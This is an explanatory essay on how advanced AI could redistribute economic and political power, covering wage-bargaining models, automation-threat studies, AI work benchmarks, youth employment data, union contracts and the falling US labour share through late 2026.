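# How advanced AI may shift economic and political power: work, electricity, taxes and rivalry between states

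## What economic and political power mean here, and how a technology can shift them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people otherwise do with their minds. The most advanced systems of 2026 write programs, design products and analyse data for hours or days with little help. If such systems keep improving, they could change how much employers depend on workers, governments on taxpayers, data centres on electricity suppliers and countries on one another. Economic and political power consist largely of dependencies like these. Economic power comes from control over work, goods, money and the means of making things. Political power comes from the ability to make rules for a territory and settle disputes in it. A new technology can make one party easier to replace and another harder, which is the main way AI could redistribute both kinds of power.

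### Power to do things and power over people

The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the ability to produce intended effects". The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, starts from that definition because it covers two kinds of power. One is the ability of a person or group to get something done, such as bringing in a harvest or building a railway. The other is the ability to make somebody else comply, which the political scientist Robert Dahl described as A getting B to do something that B would not otherwise do. An encyclopedia entry, *Interpersonal Power*, calls the first "power to" and the second "power over", and adds that power over always describes a relation between two parties.

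In his four-volume history *The Sources of Social Power*, Michael Mann makes nearly the same distinction between collective power, which people gain by cooperating, and distributive power, which some hold over others. Most real relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, disagree over pay, but neither side earns much unless they cooperate. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century. Farms and factories supported almost 7 billion people by 2010, up from 1.6 billion in 1900, and the average person lived twice as long. This growth occurred under empires, democracies and dictatorships, so one cannot infer from it who held power over others. AI could likewise make a country much richer while most of its residents lose influence, or while influence spreads more widely.

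Mann distinguishes power that works through orders, as in an army, from power that spreads without anyone directing it, as in a market, where people often experience the pressure as impersonal or even natural. Much of what AI may do to workers would be of the second kind. For example, a translator may accept a lower fee because clients have a cheaper alternative, without anyone ordering it.

### Why being hard to replace gives leverage

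One party depends on another to the extent that it wants what the other can supply and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The only plumber in a remote village can charge more or less what she likes to fix a burst pipe on a Sunday night. If four more plumbers move in, she loses most of that leverage, even though her skill hasn't changed. Firms and states gain and lose leverage in the same way. A company that makes the only machine for some step in manufacturing, or a country that refines most of the world's supply of a metal, holds a chokepoint, a stage of supply that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace.

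Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more if the deal failed. Economists call what each side would get without the deal its outside option. Someone selling a used car who already has an offer of $8,000 will not take $7,000 from the next buyer. In models of wage bargaining, economists use both sides' outside options to predict the wage. A worker's outside option might be another job, savings or unemployment benefit, while an employer's is another worker or, increasingly, a machine.

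The plumber's Sunday fee also includes what economists call rent, which is income above what it takes to get someone to supply work, capital or an asset. If she would have come out for $80 and the household paid $200, $120 of the fee is rent. This is different from the monthly rent on a flat, although a well-placed flat usually earns rent in this sense too. Parties with leverage collect rents, so a shift in leverage usually changes who gets them.

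Even when workers are needed, their leverage depends on whether they can collectively refuse to work. An employer may easily replace any one of a thousand warehouse workers but be unable to replace them all at once. Discussing Mann's work in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff observes that people without property have usually found it very difficult to organise. For much of Western history, owners had organisations while the people who worked for them did not.

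A bakery can illustrate two more terms, capital and the labour share. Capital is a produced asset used to make other things, such as the bakery's oven, software or a data centre. The labour share is the part of output or income that goes to workers. Suppose the bakery sells $1,000 worth of bread in a day, spends $400 on flour and energy, and pays $360 in wages and benefits. It has added $600 of value, and $360 of that goes to workers, so the labour share is 60%. If the owner replaces a baker with a machine that shapes the loaves, the labour share will probably fall, even if the remaining bakers get a raise.

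AI adds an input of its own, compute, which is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. AI companies own or rent warehouses full of computers to provide it. Many economists also regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is a familiar example, since it powers fridges, lifts and phone chargers.

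### Four sources of power, and how one becomes another

Power involves more than leverage over wages, because people also obey armies, officials and priests. Mann sorts the organisations that generate power into four overlapping networks. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and both churches and nationalist movements have held it. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming what nature supplies. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which in practice means the state. Domhoff notes that most theorists count armed force as one aspect of the state. Mann separates the two, partly because many historical states did not control all the armed forces on their territory and partly because generals sometimes overthrow governments.

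No source of power is the ultimate one in this scheme. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which takes different forms, none of them basic. His best illustration is a change in weapons that altered, within a few generations, how nobles, kings and merchants depended on one another. Between 1302 and 1315, foot soldiers with spears, fighting in close formation, beat mounted nobles in a string of European battles. Nobles who had defended their own estates now needed the state to raise a standing army for them. Heavy guns then made castles vulnerable and armies more expensive, so the rulers who survived were those who could win the loyalty and money of lords and merchants. Merchants lent to the state and came to favour wars that opened new markets.

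Mann argues that science has enormously increased what humanity can do, but that scientists hold very little power over others because they work for people who already have money, office or weapons. His example is nuclear physics. His argument may fit AI less well, since the companies that build the leading models also own them and sell their use. But it is still a good reason not to assume that whoever invents a technology will control it.

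*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could change how one kind of power is converted into another. It says that the printing press helped move power from the church to city merchants, and that factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists. Large undertakings still needed many people, however. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to turn money into a result on that scale has to persuade a workforce that the goal is at least acceptable. With enough capable AI, a small group could do the work without that agreement. The argument concerns AI considerably stronger than today's, and it holds only if the group also controls the compute, electricity and physical equipment the job needs.

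### Tool, replacement for some jobs, or full automation

How far AI shifts economic and political power depends on how much of the work it takes over, and people discussing the subject often switch between three cases without saying so.

AI may be a tool for workers. For example, an accountant might give it the routine parts of an audit, check the results and spend more time with clients. The firm would still need accountants, though perhaps fewer, and a good one might be worth more than before.

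AI may do some jobs entirely. If it does all the translation for a publisher of instruction manuals, the publisher stops hiring translators but still needs editors, salespeople and someone to manage the printing contract. The translators lose their leverage over that publisher. They can still look for work in other occupations, where they will compete with the people already there.

Full automation is the hypothetical state in which machines can do all economically valuable work, mental and physical. Displaced workers would have no other occupation to move to. People's bargaining power would have to come from something other than their work, such as property, public payments or the vote.

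Nobody knows when, or whether, the third case will arrive. 80,000 Hours cites a survey from before the current models in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all human occupations could be automated by 2116. The two questions sound very similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

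### What AI can do in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct measurement of how well AI does paid work. It uses 240 finished freelance projects, mostly from professionals on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. AI agents (models that can use a computer and work through many steps) received the client's brief and the input files. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

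The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by mid-2026 was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Some of that rise comes from better equipment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that early runs had a one-hour limit and computers with little of the relevant software installed. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Better models probably account for more of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after a first round of upgrades, while Fable 5.1, the version just before Fable 5.2, scored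 17.9%.

A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and some kinds of programming that evaluators could not easily inspect. Their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Brand and Burnham, whose report the research group Epoch AI published, add that every project comes with complete instructions, whereas employees spend much of the week finding out what their boss or client wants. They expect high scores to mean that people delegate and check more work and do less of it themselves. They wrote when the top score was about 4%, but their objection concerns the design of the test, so it still applies at 41.3%. It applies less to freelancers, who do sell self-contained projects.

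An AI system improves a client's outside option only if it is cheap and reliable enough to use. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at a 15.8% pass rate, more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% pass rate, it would cost about $360, and someone would still have to check which results were acceptable.

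The Center for AI Safety also found that the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models still could not do some things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Long experience or a high fee is therefore a poor guide to whose work is safe from automation. Physical work is harder to judge, because the robotics result Anthropic gives for Fable 5.2, 64.9% against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, comes from a simulation. On this evidence, AI in late 2026 is somewhere between a tool and a system that does some jobs entirely, and well short of full automation.

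### From the workplace to the ranking of states

The wider argument about power starts with production. When machines can do a job, employers need fewer people to do it. Pay then tends to fall, so income moves from wages to the owners of software, chips, land and whatever else remains scarce. This affects governments because many rely heavily on wages for their tax base, which is the income, spending and assets they can tax. A state that collects most of its revenue from a few companies needs its ordinary residents less, as taxpayers and perhaps later as soldiers and officials, and some writers expect such a state to neglect them. Between countries, those with the most compute and the means to build more gain leverage over those that have to buy access. All AI production depends on electricity, because the chips run in data centres that draw power day and night, so whoever controls generation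 or a grid connection has something AI companies cannot do without.

Any step in this chain may fail to happen. AI tools may increase demand for some workers. Income no longer paid as wages may reach the same households through pension funds, or competition may lead companies to pass it on to customers as lower prices. Governments can change what they tax. Citizens whose work nobody needs can still vote, go to court and protest. 80,000 Hours, which ranks the concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, accepts that power might stay spread out if many companies reach the frontier and competition keeps strong models available to ordinary customers. A country may not keep its lead in AI for long if its rivals can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) that is only a few months behind.

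## How machines that can replace workers weaken them in wage bargaining

A machine that could do a worker's job improves the employer's outside option, so it can lower the wage even if the employer never buys one. A standard model of wage bargaining shows by how much:

w = b + β(y − b − m)

Here w is the wage, y is what the job produces with the worker in it, b is the worker's outside option, and m is the profit the employer could make with a machine instead. If the two sides agree, they divide y between them; otherwise the worker gets b and the employer gets m. Agreeing therefore makes them better off by y − b − m in total. The wage is b plus a fraction β of that gain. This fraction, the worker's bargaining weight, is 0 for someone who has to take any offer above b and 1 for someone who can claim the whole gain.

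Suppose a job produces $100 an hour, the worker could get $40 elsewhere, and β, the worker's share of the gain from agreeing, is 0.5. Without a machine, the gain is $60 and the wage is $70. If a new machine could earn the employer $40 an hour after all its costs, the gain shrinks to $20 and the wage to $50. The worker keeps the same job, but $20 an hour has moved to the employer. If the machine could earn the employer more than $60 an hour, no wage suits both sides and the employer uses the machine.

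AI can also raise the wage. If it makes the worker more productive but cannot work alone, y rises and m stays at zero. Many AI tools probably raise both y and m.

| Case (b = $40, β = 0.5) | y | m | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $100 | $0 | $70 | $30 |
| Machine could replace the worker | $100 | $40 | $50 | $50 |
| AI helps the worker but cannot work alone | $160 | $0 | $100 | $60 |
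| AI helps the worker and could nearly replace her | $160 | $100 | $50 | $110 |

If b, what the worker could earn elsewhere, stays the same, her wage rises only if AI adds more to what the job produces with her than to m, what the employer could make without her. But b may well change, because other jobs open to her will also pay less if those employers can use the same machine. With b at $30 and m at $40, her wage is $45.

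Anything that makes a machine expensive or awkward to use lowers m, including the supplier's price, the time someone spends checking its work and the cost of its mistakes. The formula leaves out a lot. For example, many employers announce a wage and never negotiate, although they too can offer less if they have a good alternative to hiring.

### Whether the threat alone holds wages down

Leduc and Liu (2021), in *Robots or Workers?*, built this threat into a model of how firms search for staff. A firm in the model pays a fixed cost to create a vacancy, so an unfilled vacancy has value. At the start of each period, the firm learns what automating the position would cost. If the cost is low enough, it installs a robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker, and if it finds one, the two bargain over pay. If the talks fail, the firm still has its vacancy, which it can fill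 or automate later. The value of that vacancy corresponds to m in the formula.

In a boom, workers are scarce and can normally push up their pay. But automating a position also becomes more profitable in a boom, so the threat of automation grows just when workers' bargaining position would normally be strongest, and wages rise less than they otherwise would. The effect on jobs is mixed. Robots fill some positions, but firms are also more willing to create vacancies because they can automate them later, and people fill some of those vacancies.

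Leduc and Liu estimated the model on US data from 1985 to 2018, when the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 37 times as much as real wages. When they removed automation from the model, the figure dropped to about 9. Reproducing the 37 is a weak test of the model because they had fitted it to the same data. The drop to 9 is more informative, but it shows only how much automation contributes within this model, and wages may be slow to move for other reasons. Leduc and Liu repeated the argument in the published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024).

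The idea is hard to test directly because researchers must find an effect of machines that employers have not bought. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) compared US occupations using a large household survey and Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. Workers in the more automatable occupations had lower wages and gained less from experience, and the wage gap was larger where unions were stronger. However, occupations that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, and this comparison cannot fully separate the two effects.

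In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) uses a better design but finds a weaker result. He measured how much German manufacturers earned from an extra unit of labour and how much of that they paid to workers. On average, workers received 79 cents of each additional euro they generated. He then tested whether this share fell in districts more exposed to car-industry robots, judging exposure by each district's mix of industries. Demand in Germany might drive both robot purchases and pay, so he used robot adoption in six other European countries to isolate the part of the change that came from the technology. Only about 7% of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so many plants without robots could still have used the threat of buying them.

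Byambasuren found no effect across Germany as a whole, but he did find one for workers doing routine tasks in East German districts where unions covered relatively few people. One more robot per 1,000 workers there raised the ratio of what these workers generated to what they earned by 0.05. For an average routine worker in German manufacturing, that would mean earning about 75 cents of each additional euro they generate instead of 77. It is plausible that East Germans have less protection, because they have fewer employers to choose from and are reluctant to move west. But Byambasuren had divided workers into twelve groups by region, union coverage and type of task, and with that many groups, one may show an effect by chance. The estimate also became much less certain when he added robots from other industries.

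In Arnoud's data the threat costs workers more where unions are strong, and in Byambasuren's it costs them more where unions are weak. Both results are consistent with the formula. A union that raises β gives its members more to lose: the $40 machine takes the wage from $88 to $56 if β is 0.8, but only from $52 to $44 if β is 0.2. A union that makes replacement slow or expensive lowers m, which weakens the threat. German works councils, through which employees share in day-to-day decisions at their workplace, may do more of this than American unions can. The two economists also measured different things. Arnoud looked at wages, and Byambasuren looked at the gap between wages and what workers produce. The threat effect is plausible, and probably real for some workers, but nobody has yet shown that it is large across an economy.

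### Why employers automate well-paid jobs first

In the bargaining formula, a worker whom a machine could replace gives up part of her rent and keeps her job. But employers cannot always cut pay this way. A union contract, a licensing rule or a sense of fairness may keep wages high, and some firms deliberately pay more than they need to so that staff work hard. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens when such rents don't adjust.

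Automation can be profitable for an employer and still make the country slightly poorer. Suppose two equally productive workers could each earn $20 an hour in an ordinary job. One has such a job, and the other has a job that pays $30. A machine that can do either job costs $25 an hour. The employer has no reason to replace the $20 worker but saves $5 an hour by replacing the $30 worker, who then takes an ordinary job and loses $10. The net loss is $5 an hour, because the economy now spends $25 on a machine to free up labour worth $20 elsewhere.

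To find out how often this happened in the US, they divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and immigration status, and followed the groups' wages from 1980 to 2016. For 49 industries, they estimated how much of the change in the labour share came from robots, specialised machinery and software. They then worked out which groups had lost tasks, based on who did the routine jobs in each industry in 1980. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than other groups, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to theirs.

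The most telling evidence is that wage losses varied within affected groups. Wages fell by similar amounts across the lower 40% of a group, much further between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and about as much at the very top as at the bottom. This pattern would arise if machines had taken the jobs that paid unusually well for the skills involved, apart from a few that no machine could do. If automation had merely reduced demand for, say, middle-aged men without a degree, one might expect all of them to have lost about equally. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that unpleasant working conditions did not explain the higher pay. They also found that affected groups had moved out of jobs that people rarely quit, which is another sign of rent.

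They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation. Lower demand for the groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points, and lost rents account for the other 10, about a fifth of automation's effect. The savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain.

These figures rest on the assumption that between 1980 and 2016 machines took over only routine tasks, and did so at the same rate for every group in an industry. Current AI also does non-routine work, such as writing software and drafting legal documents, so the 52% can't be used to predict its effects. But employers still have more to save by automating jobs where pay is well above what the workers could earn elsewhere and can't easily come down. Many of the white-collar jobs that AI can partly do may be paid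 this way, though it is hard to know how much of a programmer's or lawyer's salary is rent and how much is payment for scarce skill.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on AI itself concerns people at the start of their careers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

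Employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

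The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Departures fell too, and among the young they fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks outright, with no such pattern in those where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is much of what a new graduate brings, and that it complements knowledge gained through years of practice.

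Base pay hardly changed. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the bargaining formula, in which a better machine lowers the wages of people who already have jobs. It fits better with firms finding it awkward to cut salaries but easy not to advertise positions. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI, so they may miss some of the adjustment. Pay could also be affected later, because a graduate who spends a year without an offer will have a worse outside option at her next interview.

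It is much less clear how much of the 19% is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they report several that weaken the case. The strongest of these is that in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment growth between 2022 and 2024 differed by only 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the payroll figures may exaggerate the gap in the country as a whole.

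Education may also explain part of the decline. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the decline for the most exposed young workers relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9. Young graduates may have fared worse for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the things formal education teaches.

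Other explanations also have weaknesses. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT, but they had returned to their usual position by late 2022 and then kept falling for over three years. Some economists blame the rise in interest rates in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect overall employment, but they doubt that rates explain a fall concentrated among new entrants. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online profiles and job advertisements, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll data.

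Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, the most sceptical reading, judges the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the size of the effect. But the gap has widened for more than three years and varies with how people use AI in each occupation, so it would be surprising if AI had nothing to do with it.

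### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. They compared people who took up chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years later, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out one larger than 2%. In a 2026 summary of the study, which covers 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, 98% of users say chatbots have not changed their earnings.

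An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), helps explain why. Users saved an average of 3% of their time, and only 3–7% of the productivity gain reached their pay. Even at the top of that range, someone on $50,000 would get about $100 more a year, far too little to detect in the records. In the formula, y had barely changed. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks for the same employer.

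Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs in exposed Danish occupations had also declined, but AI-adopting firms were not responsible for the decline. This is evidence against the view that firms brought in chatbots and then stopped hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against a threat effect. If employers across an occupation hold back on pay or hiring because they expect AI to improve, workers at adopting and non-adopting firms suffer alike, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

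The Danish records also end in December 2024, when AI at work mostly meant a chatbot that drafted text or answered questions. Agents that can finish a day's programming on their own came later and would raise m by much more. The study is good evidence that AI can spread through offices very quickly without changing what people earn, but it does not cover 2026.

### The US job market in late 2026

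National figures do not look like mass replacement. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

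The layoff count may be wrong in either direction. A company with falling sales might prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, and one that is replacing people with AI might prefer not to mention it. More importantly, the count misses people who were never hired and wages that would otherwise have risen. Slow hiring weakens workers' bargaining power even when unemployment is low. Employees are fairly safe in their jobs, but they can't credibly threaten to leave if no one else is recruiting.

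### What unions have won

Unions have had some success in negotiating contract limits on machines. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and its contract with the Hollywood studios let writers refuse to use AI. It also stopped studios from treating an AI draft as source material. Otherwise a studio could have generated a bad script and paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of them for a film, and pay the actor for the days of work the replica replaces. Both clauses lower m because they reduce how much a studio saves by using the machine.

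The dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts went further in its 2025 contract, which bars port equipment that works without any human involvement. Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas settled for more modest contracts in 2023, which give them advance notice of new technology and $2,000 in severance pay per year of service if they lose their jobs to it. Severance pay improves b but leaves the employer free to automate.

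These unions could stop production because in 2023 no AI system could write a good series or play the lead in a film, and ships have to unload at some port. Customer service staff or translators who walked out today might prompt their employer to try AI. Unions cover only about one in ten US workers, and their contracts expire and don't bind competitors that never signed them. If a new studio makes films cheaply with AI, the established ones earn less from each job, so y falls and there is less to bargain over.

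### Workers whom AI makes harder to replace

Some workers, most clearly those who build data centres, have gained leverage because AI companies need them. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counted. An electrician who can wire a data centre is in a strong bargaining position when a month's delay leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Coal miners once had similar leverage over the power supply. But much of this construction work will last only as long as companies keep building.

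AI researchers have done even better. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people could do the work and several rich companies wanted them, so they had very strong outside options. This advantage will last only until AI can do most of the research itself.

For experienced workers in ordinary occupations, the gains are much smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 41–49 grew slightly faster in occupations where AI mainly helps people with their work, by about 2.4% for each standard step up in that kind of use. In Denmark, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work, than for other Danes. These workers were too few to affect the average, and they may have been ambitious or well placed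 to begin with.

An experienced worker's bargaining power also depends partly on how many others have the same experience. If firms train fewer juniors now, there will be fewer senior workers in ten years, and those who remain could ask for higher pay. Employers would then have a stronger reason to automate senior work as well.

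## Whether income moves from workers to owners of capital

Workers as a group can keep most of a country's income even when many of them lose bargaining power, because machines that take over some jobs may make the remaining ones more valuable. Whether workers keep that share depends mainly on how easily capital can replace labour across the whole economy, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5.

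### What the elasticity of substitution decides

If employers pay labour and capital what each adds to output, and σ stays constant, income divides as follows:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K/L is capital per worker, and c is a constant that depends on technology. More capital per worker lowers capital's share of income when σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1.

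Suppose the labour share starts at 60%, so the ratio on the left is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and the labour share rises to about 94%. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2.1 and the labour share falls to about 32%. The table gives the same results in dollars per worker, with technology unchanged.

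| Case | Output | Wage | Income of capital owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 0.5 | $156 | $146 | $10 | 94% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 1 | $251 | $151 | $100 | 60% |
| Ten times the capital, σ = 2 | $348 | $112 | $236 | 32% |

At σ = 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a quarter of their former income. A bakery with ten times as many ovens and no more bakers would leave most of the ovens unused, so ovens would rent for very little and bakers would be in great demand. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare the owners to people who own every oasis in a desert and dig new ones until the desert is a swamp. They earn less because the price of water falls by a larger factor than the amount they have to sell rises.

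Wages rise in every row, including the one where the labour share nearly halves. For wages to fall, AI must compete with workers for something that doesn't grow along with it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an example in which AI and workers both need ordinary machines and buildings. In that model, adding AI lowers the labour share once σ exceeds 1, but lowers wages only once σ exceeds about 3.

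Most estimates of σ are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. They also note that advanced economies with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. But these estimates describe past technology. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that a well-known US estimate of 0.5–0.7 concerns traditional capital, not AI. A forklift needs a driver, while an AI agent that can finish a whole project needs much less human help. AI will probably raise σ, but nobody knows whether σ will exceed 1 for the economy as a whole.

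### When a smaller share means higher pay

The hourly wage is output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so automation can reduce the share and still raise the wage. If an hour of work produces $100 and workers get 60%, they earn $60. If automation raised output to $125 and cut the share to 52%, the wage would rise to $65. If output rose only to $110, the same cut in the share would lower the wage to about $57.

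In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, under fairly general conditions, one labour share between zero and 100% gives the highest wage, and that this share depends only on capital per worker. They compare technologies that use the same amount of capital per worker but divide the work differently between people and machines. If machines do nearly everything, the labour share is close to zero, and so is the wage. If people do nearly everything, workers get almost all the output, but there may be little of it because the machines contribute so little. A country with a labour share above the wage-maximising level can raise its average wage by automating more.

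Autor and Kausik then estimated that the labour share was above the level that maximises wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, using data for 1954–2019 for the US and from 1995 onwards for the others. In the US, a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth over those 65 years to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

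The estimates are less reliable than the theorem, because the sign of the US result appears to depend on the unit used to measure capital, which should not affect a finding about wages. The estimates depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. In the US, capital per hour worked is a few hundred dollars, so its logarithm is positive if capital is counted in dollars and negative if it is counted in thousands of dollars.

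The theorem also assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik warn that if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power or are extracting rents, wages fall too, with no extra output to make up for it. For example, a company that raises its prices after its last rival closes gets a larger share of income without producing more. Automation that removes unusually well-paid jobs, and with them the rents that Acemoglu and Restrepo measured, may also add little to output. Even when the average wage rises, some workers may earn less.

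### The US labour share in 2026

Workers received 53.0% of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The highest was 66.2%, in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

Small changes in this series mean little until the data have been revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave an even lower figure for the previous quarter. The bureau has since revised its data back to 2021, and its new indexes for labour costs and prices imply about 53.4% for that quarter.

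A second official measure, the share of gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits, has dropped below half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is under 50%. It is lower than the bureau's figure partly because it counts only employees, while the bureau adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The bureau's series also leaves out government, farms, nonprofits and households.

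Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* calculates that one percentage point of US national income is about $300 billion, or nearly $2,000 a year for each worker. A one-point fall in workers' share of that income costs the average worker this much only if output would have been the same without whatever caused the fall.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before AI could have caused it. In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken calculates that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Economists have blamed the earlier decline on older kinds of automation, foreign competition, dominant firms, weaker unions and an ageing population. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022), Grossman and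 Oberfield found that the published explanations together account for the decline "many times over". At least some of those estimates must therefore be much too high, and an estimate of AI's contribution could easily be too high as well.

Prakken argues that the labour share, correctly measured, did not fall between ChatGPT's release and early 2026. The official series counts taxes on production and imports as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. US import duties have risen sharply, so the official share falls even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. If a business sector produces $100, and pays $53 to workers and $5 in import duties, workers get 53% of the total but 56% of what is left after the duties.

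Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, disagrees. In a speech reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*, he acknowledged the measurement problems but said that a clear downward trend remains after adjusting for them, and that the past year's decline was especially steep. Barr and Prakken may be describing different periods, because Prakken's data end in March 2026. The bureau's revised index numbers imply that its own measure fell from about 54.0% to 53.0% over the next two quarters.

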